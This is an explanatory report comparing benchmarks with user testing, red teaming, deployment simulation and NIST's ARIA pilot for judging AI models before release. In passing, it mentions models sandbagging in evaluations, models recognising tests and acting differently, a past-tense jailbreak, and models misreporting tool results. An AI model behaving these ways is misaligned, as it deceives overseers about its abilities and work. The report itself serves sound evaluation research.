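# Testing AI models with users and case studies before release, alongside benchmarks

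## What benchmarks leave out and why developers misjudge future use

AI developers test each new model before releasing it, and the best-known results are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that scores can be compared across models. It might contain four hundred multiple-choice biology questions, or programming problems where an answer counts as correct if the code passes automatic checks. A candidate model is a finished or nearly finished model that its developer is considering for release.

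After release, people use the model in ways that no benchmark covers. They paste in a lease and ask whether to sign it, argue with the model for two hours, or build it into a product for somebody else's customers. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. A benchmark score can be precise and still have little external validity.

Developers still have good reasons to use benchmarks. Running one requires no volunteers and takes little time, so a team can score every new version of a model overnight and notice if a recent change made it worse at arithmetic, for example. Other teams can run the same tasks to check the score, and models from rival companies can be compared on one scale. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that the field should stop relying on such scores, but it credits benchmarks with making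 standardised comparison possible.

The other main kinds of test give up some of that convenience to get closer to what happens after launch.

| Test | What happens | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | The candidate model answers real past conversations, so that the developer can estimate how it will behave after release | A developer feeds 50,000 of last month's requests to the new model and counts the unwarranted refusals |
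| Red teaming | Testers deliberately try to make the system fail or break its rules | A chemist spends a week trying to coax out a dangerous recipe |
| Test-user programme | A chosen group gets early access, uses the model for its own purposes and reports back | Forty accountants use the model while closing the March books |
| Case study | Someone documents an attempt at one real piece of work and judges it against a standard set in advance | A translator has the model draft a museum catalogue, and an editor applies the museum's usual criteria |
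| Controlled user study | Experimenters randomly assign people to do set tasks with or without the model | Two hundred volunteers plan a household budget, half of them with the model |
| Field trial | People use the model in their real work or a real service, with their own tasks and consequences | A clinic's front desk writes its appointment letters with the model for a month |
| A/B test | A random share of users gets the new model and the rest keep the old one | One user in a hundred gets the new model for a week, and the developer compares complaints |

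An A/B test is a borderline case of pre-release testing because some members of the public are already using the new model. It counts as pre-release only in the sense that most users do not have it yet.

### Why future use is hard to foresee

Older AI systems were easier to test. A credit-scoring model, for example, uses a fixed list of facts about an applicant to predict whether the applicant will repay. Its developer can keep some past applicants out of the training data, have the model predict whether they repaid, and count the errors. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that such a test has an obvious target, covers the range of inputs the system will receive, and gives the same result to anyone who repeats it. A general-purpose model has no single task to test against, so evaluators measure broad capabilities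 such as reasoning. Wang and her co-authors think the link between those capabilities and performance on particular real tasks is often quite tenuous.

A chat box accepts any text, so nobody can list every possible input, and a benchmark can only test a sample. That sample is also unrepresentative. A score on exam questions supports conclusions about similar questions, but a real request may leave out half the facts and include a twelve-page attachment. Users also decide what the model is for. A company may launch an assistant for web search, and people may use it for companionship.

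Many users never deal with the developer, because they use a product that another firm has built on the model. That firm may add its own instructions and documents, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its own examples. Wang and colleagues note that a firm can do this without knowing how the original model was made, and that the original developer may not know that it is happening or why. The same model can write children's stories in one product and legal documents in another, and quite different things can go wrong in each.

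Records of past use are least useful for predicting future use where a new model has improved most. People stop asking for what the old model cannot do, so its logs contain few such requests. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that customers began using the company's models to condense large amounts of qualitative feedback once this became feasible.

The way people use a model also changes while the model stays the same. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, a subject that an older set of health questions would barely cover. Another thought that people's expectations of a model change with how long and how heavily their community has used it. OpenAI was late to recognise how many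 people had started asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

Then there is the sheer number of users. Suppose that one conversation in a million contains some odd request. A service with 100 million conversations a day will meet it about 100 times daily. A tester who draws *n* past conversations at random has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ of seeing it even once. For 10,000 conversations that comes to about 1%. To have a 95% chance, the tester needs roughly three million. (As a rule of thumb, divide three by the frequency of the thing you are looking for.)

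### What developers have admitted after launch

OpenAI opened GPT-3, an early large language model, to outside programmers and researchers in June 2020, at first as a private beta. Its staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with the later programming model Codex, for malware. The company reported in 2022 that it had since stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including some it had not anticipated and others it had not expected to be so common. Its examples include spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies.

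OpenAI had already based a safeguard on the mistaken forecast. Known influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles, so the company capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study of long-form writing then showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts might be the greater risk. It also found that existing benchmark datasets often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some measured one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped everything under toxicity. Many tested the model with multiple-choice questions, although customers were using it to write, or with prompts in a style that customers seldom used.

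In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of preview users a chat mode in its Bing search engine. Microsoft (2023) later wrote that it had adopted "state-of-the-art methods" to identify, measure and mitigate harms before release. A week into the preview, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that 71% of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs up, but that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone the company had not intended. Fortune (2023) reported that the bot told one user, who turned out to be a journalist, that it felt "betrayed and angry". A few people had chatted for two hours, and Microsoft listed "social entertainment" among the uses it "didn't fully envision".

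Microsoft soon capped chats at five turns, each made up of one question and one reply. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the post announcing the cap, it reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The following week, Microsoft raised the cap to six turns and conceded in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that internal testing would not typically uncover long, intricate chats.

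One per cent is common enough that, by the rule of thumb above, about 300 randomly chosen real conversations would have given a 95% chance of including one of that length. Microsoft lacked conversations by people who behaved like its users, and more short internal chats would not have helped. The company said in its defence that it had opened the preview to find atypical uses. That is partly fair, but the preview had testers in more than 169 countries, and the press was reporting their transcripts within days.

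Google's case is stronger evidence against the idea that user testing solves the problem, because Google had done a lot of it. AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes at the top of search results. MarTech's *Google rolls out AI Overviews for more complex searches* reports that users could opt in from May 2023, that Google tried the feature on a subset of users in March 2024, and that the general US launch followed that May. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, posted later the same month, the company had also done red teaming, evaluated samples of typical queries and run tests on a share of live search traffic.

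A user then asked Google how many rocks to eat. Almost nobody had asked this before, and almost no serious web page discussed it. A geological software provider had republished a satirical article on the subject, so the system produced an overview that linked to the provider's website. Other overviews drew on jokes in discussion forums, including a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on satire and user-written content. It also complained, with some justification, that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake.

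Google reported content-policy violations in less than one in every seven million unique queries that produced an overview. A tester would need at least 21 million queries to have a 95% chance of finding one. Google's rate covers content such as harmful or obscene material, and does not measure how often the overviews were wrong. The rocks question and Bing's long chats expose different weaknesses. A sample of typical queries excludes strange ones by design, and live traffic cannot include questions nobody has thought to ask yet, though red teamers could have tried nonsense questions.

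All of these accounts come from companies explaining an embarrassment, and it suits them to say that nobody could have foreseen it. Long chats in particular would have been easy to test. The accounts are better evidence that developers misjudged how people would use their models than that these mistakes were unavoidable.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. It attributes the gap to three limitations of current tests.

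Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can sometimes find the right option through a shortcut that would not help it write the answer itself, which makes its score too high. Scores can also be too low, because in some experiments models have underperformed during evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging.

The second limitation is that even a sound measure of an ability may fail to predict behaviour with real users. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. A developer who looked only at the scores would have seen no reason to hold the warm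 models back. In medicine, models that pass licensing exams have helped members of the public much less than their marks would suggest. Another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions, found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results.

Mondal and Bhardwaj went through 28 documented deployments and sorted the ways in which a good score can mislead:

- The score may stand in for something it does not track. Code generators that do well on programming benchmarks still put security holes in nearly 40% of their solutions in one of the studies they cite.
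- It may capture a moment when the outcome of interest takes months, as when students finish an exercise with AI help and cannot do the next one alone.
- It may be an average that conceals a group for whom the system works badly.

The collection shows how scores can mislead, but it is a poor guide to how often they do, since its examples are mostly known failures. Some examples also involve older predictive systems, such as a hospital model for detecting sepsis that did well in internal validation and then missed 67% of sepsis cases.

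The remaining limitation in the *International AI Safety Report* is that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model can fail. Researchers have bypassed a model's refusals just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Developers and regulators also struggle to keep track of all the applications that run on one model, and they cannot test for a use they have not heard of. Better benchmark design can improve measurement and tests with users can improve prediction, but neither removes this limitation, as the AI Overviews launch showed.

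Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change how the model behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a more recent expert statement, leaves open how reliably future systems will recognise well-designed tests as tests. It also reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they have done reliably on real tasks.

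### Ability and reliability

Part of the gap comes from how testers score answers. A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right on one attempt. Someone who relies on a model for the same kind of task every day needs it to be right every time, and the chance of that falls quickly as the number of tasks grows. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, and twenty in a row about 54%.

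*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures this directly. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the team ran 18 models on them several times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four attempts was enough, they reached 100%, so they were able to answer the prompts but did not do so reliably. For the least reliable of the 18 models, the lenient and strict scores differed by 80 percentage points.

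These error rates don't represent everyday use, because the team kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who works only with text would see fewer. Still, the drop from about 97% to 86% is large for the best models available in late 2026 on tasks this simple, and a conventional score would not have shown it. *Humanity's First Exam* is itself a benchmark, which suggests that better scoring can recover some of what benchmarks usually miss, but it doesn't help developers predict what people will ask.

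### How the builders of benchmarks see them

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark builders who had worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. The interviewees wanted their benchmarks to measure progress, allow comparison between companies and hold developers to account. But those in industry did not use published benchmarks to judge the safety of systems already in service. They described constantly changing internal evaluations that draw on red teaming, user logs and user feedback. One interviewee suspected that companies often publish safety benchmarks for public relations. Another worried that good results give developers a false sense of safety.

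Some of their difficulties come from using a fixed scoring rule, which requires agreement about the right answer. The interviewee who worked on mental health found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. They needed group training sessions and several rounds of labelling to reach enough agreement. Another builder thought it was a mistake to force agreement at all, because a stereotype that matters in one country may mean little in another.

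The builders also knew that their benchmarks were becoming outdated. Once a prompt is public, developers soon collect it as training data for new models, so one interviewee estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. He was the only one of the five who regularly updated his benchmark. The others had made no changes since publication and planned none, because updating takes time and money and they had little incentive. One had put his benchmark online, presented it at a conference and never found out whether any developer had adopted it.

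Five people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, are not a representative sample of the field. But their accounts agree with earlier interviews, cited by Li and colleagues, in which people who use benchmarks at work often considered them insufficient for making decisions. Companies rarely share their internal evaluations, so outsiders mostly see benchmark scores, which these builders do not rely on.

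## Choosing the questions and matching each to a test

No developer can afford to run every kind of test on every release, so the choice has to start from the decision that the results will inform. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to add a chatbot to its app to answer customers' questions about their medicines (the example is invented). "Is the chatbot ready?" is too vague to test, but the chain can break it into questions that are not:

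- **Can the chatbot do the task?** Pharmacists write several hundred questions with known answers and score the replies, which makes a small benchmark. Case studies can add harder work, such as reviewing one patient's full list of prescriptions.
- **Do people succeed with it?** Customers may misread a correct answer. A controlled user study can compare what they understand with and without the chatbot.
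- **What goes wrong in ordinary use?** Customers have to bring their own questions, in a test-user programme or a field trial.
- **How often does it go wrong?** This takes a large number of conversations, from deployment simulation or an A/B test.
- **What could a determined person make it do?** Red teamers try to find out.

The chain should use these questions to test the finished app, not only the model inside it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, explains that a model that invents historical facts may invent a refund policy when it is used as a customer-service chatbot. The institute advises evaluators to access the system the way users do, with the same filters, memory and connected tools.

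It also helps to write down before testing which answers would change the decision. Singapore AISI suggests two kinds of threshold. Some failures are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and if one occurs, the developer fixes it and retests. For the rest, a comparison is often easier to defend than an absolute number. For example, the pharmacy could compare the chatbot with its existing telephone line.

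A zero-tolerance rule is hard to apply. The pharmacy may decide not to release a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses, but a test can only show that the chatbot recommended none in the conversations somebody checked.

### How rare a failure a test can detect

Dividing three by a failure's frequency, *p*, gives roughly the number of independent uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ for small *p*. This falls to 5% when np equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. Conversely, after *n* uses with no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

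Doctors have long used this rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. It works for *n* above 30. For smaller *n*, the tester has to solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 exactly. Ten successful case studies rule out only failure rates above 26%, and one rules out only rates above 95%.

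Suppose pharmacists check 2,000 test conversations and find no dangerous dose. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous doses is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the app will handle 20,000 conversations a day, it could still give as many as 30 dangerous doses daily. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations had an 82% chance of not appearing in the test. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the pharmacists would need to check 300,000 conversations and find no dangerous dose.

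They can test fewer conversations by choosing ones about doses. If one conversation in 50 is about doses, 2,000 conversations about doses contain as many chances for this failure as 100,000 ordinary ones. This reduction depends on the pharmacists being right that the failure occurs in conversations about doses.

The arithmetic is also too optimistic if the 2,000 conversations came from 40 people who used the app 50 times each, because each person keeps asking about the same illness, in the same language and with the same habits of phrasing. If one customer in 50 writes in Portuguese, and the chatbot always gets doses wrong in Portuguese, the failure affects 2% of conversations, and 2,000 independent conversations would almost certainly reveal it. But the chance that none of the 40 testers writes in Portuguese is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%, and in that case another thousand conversations with the same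 people would not reveal the failure.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of uses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of uses per person and ρ is the correlation between two uses by the same person. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 2,000 conversations count as about 340 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.15% to roughly 0.9%. If ρ is 1, as in the Portuguese case, they count as 40. The correction is only approximate for rare failures, and the tester usually has to guess ρ, but guessing is better than treating every conversation as independent.

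Someone also has to notice the failure, and a customer who needs a chatbot's advice on doses probably can't reliably spot a dangerous one. If testers report only a third of the failures they meet, 2,000 uses without a report provide about as much evidence as 670 uses that an expert has checked and found free of failures.

### Comparing the methods

The table below applies this arithmetic to invented but plausible test sizes. Costs and times are rough estimates. The last column assumes that the uses tested are independent and similar to those after release, and that testers notice every failure, so real tests will do worse.

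| Test | Realism | Cost | Speed | Who bears the risk | Rarest failure it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Low: fixed tasks, no users | Low once built | Hours | Nobody | 500 tasks: 1 in 170, among similar tasks |
| Deployment simulation | Medium: real requests, but nobody reacts to the new answers | Low to medium | Days | Nobody directly, though past users' privacy is at stake | 50,000 conversations: 1 in 17,000 |
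| Red teaming | High for attacks, low for ordinary use | Medium to high | Days to weeks | The testers | Any failure that a tester thinks to look for, but with no estimate of its rate |
| Test-user programme | High: people's own purposes, but selected people | Medium | Weeks | The test users | 40 people, 50 uses each: 1 in 670 uses, or 1 in 13 people |
| Case study | High for one piece of work | Medium per case | Days to weeks | Anyone who relies on the result | 10 cases: 1 in 4 |
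| Controlled user study | Medium: real people, set tasks | High | Weeks to months | The volunteers | 100 people using the model: 1 in 33 people |
| Field trial | Very high | High | Months | Workers and the people they serve | 1,200 pieces of work: 1 in 400 |
| A/B test | Very high: the live service | Low for an existing service | Days to weeks | The public | 7 million conversations: 1 in 2.3 million |

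Before release, the tests in which people pursue their own purposes are too small to find rare failures. The A/B test is both realistic and large, but it exposes the public to risk. Given the column on risk, it is sensible to start with the tests that expose nobody and bring in people once the obvious faults are gone. Results from one method can also guide another. If a test user reports a strange answer, the developer can search 50,000 replayed conversations for similar ones.

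A controlled user study looks poor in the last column because it serves a different purpose. It estimates whether people do better with the model than without it, which the larger tests of the model's answers cannot measure.

Red teaming is the hardest method in the table to compare with the others. A clever tester may find a one-in-a-billion failure in an afternoon, so the number of successful attacks doesn't show how often customers will meet the problem. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a lack of agreement on the method's scope, structure and assessment criteria. It also notes that most testing is limited to English and warns that exposure to harmful material can hurt testers. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often neglected the context of use and did not specify who was at risk. Many concentrated on single questions and answers,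 so they would have missed the failures in long chats that embarrassed Microsoft.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put the same applications through several of these tests in ARIA 0.1, the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots built on language models. The testing took place in late 2024, so the pilot's method is now more useful than its results.

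NIST wrote three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot must discuss a series without revealing what happens after a given episode, which stands in for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it must respect a person's diet and allergies, which stands in for serving different groups of people equally well. In Pathfinder, it plans trips, which tests whether it confidently makes things up.

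NIST ran each scenario at three levels. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, gave each level its own questions:

1. **Model testing** asks whether the application and its safeguards work as claimed. Testers send a short list of fixed prompts. The Meal Planner list has eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy, a guest with coeliac disease and a budget of $50.
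2. **Red teaming** asks how many violations people can produce, and under what conditions the safeguards fail or hold. Any adult resident of the United States could sign up, and Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled.
3. **Field testing** asks how often people meet good or bad content in regular use, how they perceive it, and what they intend to do next. Testers received a general task, such as planning a meal that fits their own diet, and chatted until they had what they needed.

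The field testers then filled in a questionnaire. They rated the information on seven-point scales, such as inaccurate to accurate. They also said whether it had conflicted with their requirements and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort this took. They could also describe harmful results outside the scenario. Finding problems nobody had listed is one purpose of using people, and a NIST official quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* gave it as a reason for the layered design.

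Trained annotators judged the conversations separately. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Annotators first decide whether the chatbot broke a guardrail, either by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss any television also fails. If there was a violation, they then assess the quality of the content, the course of the conversation, and the chatbot's style and usefulness. Otherwise they assess only usefulness. NIST did not tell annotators which level a conversation came from, though an attack is often easy to recognise.

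### How ARIA turns judgements into scores

NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications in the appendices of the pilot report. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is worse. The brackets in the table show the annotators' score, then the testers'.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 (3.52, 2.24) | 2.36 (3.06, 1.67) | 2.88 |
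| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 (3.75, 3.34) | 4.29 (3.58, 5.00) | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 (3.74, 3.05) | 2.80 (3.56, 2.03) | 6.30 |

The score for red teaming or field testing is the average of the two figures in brackets. For Pathfinder's red teaming, (3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88. The fixed prompts have only an annotators' score, because no person was using the chatbot. The overall score is the worst of the three levels' scores. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) confirms both rules and adds that some field-testing scores use medians. The published numbers show that each field testers' score is the median of their answers to five questions, while the annotators' scores are averages.

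Using the worst level's score as the overall score stops a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another. The Meal Planner's three levels average 4.16, which looks unremarkable, but its worst level scores 6.30. The rule also gives the level with the noisiest data a lot of influence, because the highest of three uncertain scores tends to be too high. The Meal Planner's 6.30 comes from a small sample of scripted conversations, while its field testers were fairly content.

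Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for that difference. The users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the model may perform poorly on isolated automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The pilot does not show which explanation is correct, and they have very different implications for a release. If the users did miss faults, for example, their satisfaction is a warning sign.

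Pathfinder shows the opposite pattern, with an excellent result on fixed prompts and worse ones with people. Some of this could be an artefact, because annotators answered extra questions about the red-teaming and field-testing conversations. However, both patterns remain when averaging only the five annotator questions common to all levels, which gives 0.72, 3.04 and 2.13 for Pathfinder, and 6.30, 3.41 and 2.84 for the Meal Planner. Fixed prompts made Pathfinder look better than it did with people and the Meal Planner look worse, so a developer could not correct for the difference by marking scores down.

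The scores do not show that the Meal Planner is twice as risky as Pathfinder. NIST warns that comparisons across the applications are not meaningful because each had a different task, and Greenberg and colleagues refuse to rank the models because the scores have no estimate of uncertainty. That uncertainty must be large, since the scores draw on 196 annotated sessions, 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Even if all 19 field testers had used the same application, there would have been a 14% chance that none of them encountered a problem affecting one person in ten. NIST expects that later field tests may involve several thousand people.

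The annotators are another source of doubt. Seven people made 1,582 sets of judgements on 508 conversations, and most categories had only two annotators. On whether a chatbot had broken a guardrail, the initial judgements were 185 yes, 445 no and 111 "unable to determine". The calibrated judgements, made after discussion of difficult cases, were 49 yes and 218 no. Among clear answers, the share of violations fell from 29% to 18%. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole difference, but a violation rate this sensitive to how annotators work is a weak basis for a release threshold.

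Schwartz and colleagues planned for annotators to seek consensus and, if they couldn't reach it, to record the disagreement rather than take a majority vote. This is sensible because two careful people may disagree about an ambiguous case. But averaging the scores at a higher level hides the disagreement again. Some items also barely distinguish between applications. In field testing, annotators scored Pathfinder 7.41 for superfluous information and the other two applications 7.42. These near-identical scores probably reflect the annotators or the scale more than the chatbots themselves.

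Annotators and users can also notice different things in the same conversation. In TV Spoilers, field testers' answers about whether they had seen spoilers produced a score of 0.0, the best possible, while annotators scored guardrail violations at 3.26. Part of the annotators' score may reflect permitted content that the chatbot withheld. Testers may also have missed some spoilers, since someone who hasn't watched a series can't always tell that a plot detail comes from a later episode. A developer who relied on the questionnaire would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

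Finally, the setting was artificial, and NIST itself refers to "pseudo-real world conditions". Despite the name, ARIA's field testing was not a field trial in the sense used here, because people did assigned tasks through a test interface and didn't have to use the results. The scenarios are also substitutes, and a chatbot that withholds the ending of *Friends* may still reveal something dangerous. NIST left each round of evaluation to establish how well the substitutes work. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also rules out using the programme for oversight or certification, so a low score was never meant as permission to release.

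### FRAME: making user studies comparable

ARIA tested several applications with a common procedure, but an organisation deciding whether to adopt a chatbot wants results for its own staff and customers. Local pilots can provide these, but they rarely record things in the same way, so their findings are hard to combine. To address this, Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, who both worked on ARIA's design, introduce the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026).

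The plan has two main parts. In a "testing sandbox", large panels of remote participants use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe what they did, including when they ignored an answer, worked around it or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions cover the same scenarios in parallel. Human scorers and a language model then score both sets of conversations with the same guides. If the panel struggles where the scripted sessions go smoothly, the difference shows how much the scripts leave out. If the human scorers find problems that the language model misses, the automated scoring is at fault.

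A "metrics hub" would turn the results into six categories of indicators, including how much people use a system, how much rework it causes and whether some groups of people have to work harder for the same result. Schwartz and Waters treat variation in how people use AI, which they call "user entropy", as something to measure.

FRAME would use panels of specialists, such as qualified nurses, to recreate typical work at a hospital or transport company, so the organisation would not have to hand over private data. Sponsors would pay for trials, while the university's rules would govern methods and publication. Sharing the panels could make such studies affordable for organisations that could never recruit thousands of testers themselves.

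There is little evidence yet that FRAME works. Schwartz and Waters cite earlier research to support their diagnosis, but they report no results from a FRAME trial. Their main example, a transport company deciding which steps to automate, is hypothetical, and they leave the formulas for the indicators to later work. Common scenarios also make results comparable by removing some of the freedom that makes real use hard to predict, and adding participants will not solve that problem. Panel members' reports may also miss failures, as the field testers' answers about spoilers suggest. The proposal would be much stronger if FRAME's predictions of how a system would fare at several workplaces proved more accurate than predictions from benchmark scores or a small local pilot.

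## Replaying past conversations through the new model

Deployment simulation lets a developer with a model already in service see how a candidate model would answer real requests before it is released. The most detailed test of the method so far is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which OpenAI published in June 2026.

Nobody receives the new model's replies, so a dangerous reply harms nobody. The developer can also change the model and rerun the same conversations before testing it with people.

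### The five steps

1. **Sample past conversations.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. **Generate the next reply.** The candidate answers the message in conditions as close as possible to the live service, including tools such as web search.
3. **Look for new faults.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
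4. **Freeze the graders and estimate rates.** For each kind of misbehaviour, the developer writes instructions for a grader, which is itself a language model, and then stops changing them. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check the forecast after release.** The same graders run on real conversations with the new model. The developer checks whether the audit missed an important new fault, whether known faults became more or less common as predicted, and how close the rates were.

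Suppose a grader flags 30 of 100,000 replayed replies for claiming to have finished work that the model never did. The forecast is then 30 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 45 per 100,000, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues report most errors as ratios like this, so forecasts of 20 and 5 are equally wrong when the real rate is 10.

The fifth step is unusual because the rate in the live service after release can show that a forecast, such as 30 in 100,000, was wrong. A benchmark score does not predict any particular rate, so it cannot be checked this way.

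### Whose conversations

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they reply.

Replaying a conversation reuses text that a person wrote for another purpose. OpenAI used conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It removed identifying details automatically and published only aggregate results. It excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, traffic from its Enterprise, Codex and developer services, and every conversation with an attached file. Automatic removal does not guarantee anonymity, since an unusual job and a small town can together identify someone who isn't named.

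These exclusions affect the forecasts too. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and the request with a twelve-page attachment is missing. Removing details can also distort the grading. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, OpenAI suspected that its de-identification was causing false alarms about fabricated facts. This could happen if the software replaces a name in the user's message, making a correct reply look invented.

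### How accurate the forecasts were

The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouragement of delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

The main comparison was with "Challenging Prompts", a benchmark of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI uses in launch decisions. It covers nine of the 20 categories. Over the three changes of model, the real rate in one of those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would become rarer. The rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 turns, and Challenging Prompts missed this as well.

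The score of 12 out of 13 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Three of the benchmark's six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored a perfect zero on the difficult prompts, so the benchmark predicted no change. Without those three cases, the method got nine out of ten right and the benchmark got seven. In addition, nine of the 13 cases come from releases the team analysed retrospectively.

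A developer also can't know before release which changes will be large. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, both close to chance. Over all 27 cases, simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its tests, recording its forecasts and scoring rules before seeing the results. Its hypotheses included that simulation would be more accurate than a "no change" forecast, in which each fault stays as common as it was in GPT-5.2, and more accurate than estimates based on the difficult prompts. The table shows the number of categories in which simulation came closer. The *p*-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

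| Version of the forecasts | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but with the results unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with errors corrected after seeing the results | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Simulation never convincingly beat a forecast of "no change". The only simulation forecasts made before release did not convincingly beat the difficult prompts either. The April version did convincingly beat them, after the team had made the replay more realistic. The team then found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured simulation. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against the difficult prompts is not confirmatory.

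Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so a prediction of no change was hard to beat. Simulation came closer to the actual rate than that prediction did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine.

The overall result also depends heavily on a few common faults. Simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It forecast 198 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate rose from 65 to 207. That forecast was much closer than GPT-5.2's rate would have been, but simulation lost almost exactly that advantage on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 and the real rate rose from 268 to 322.

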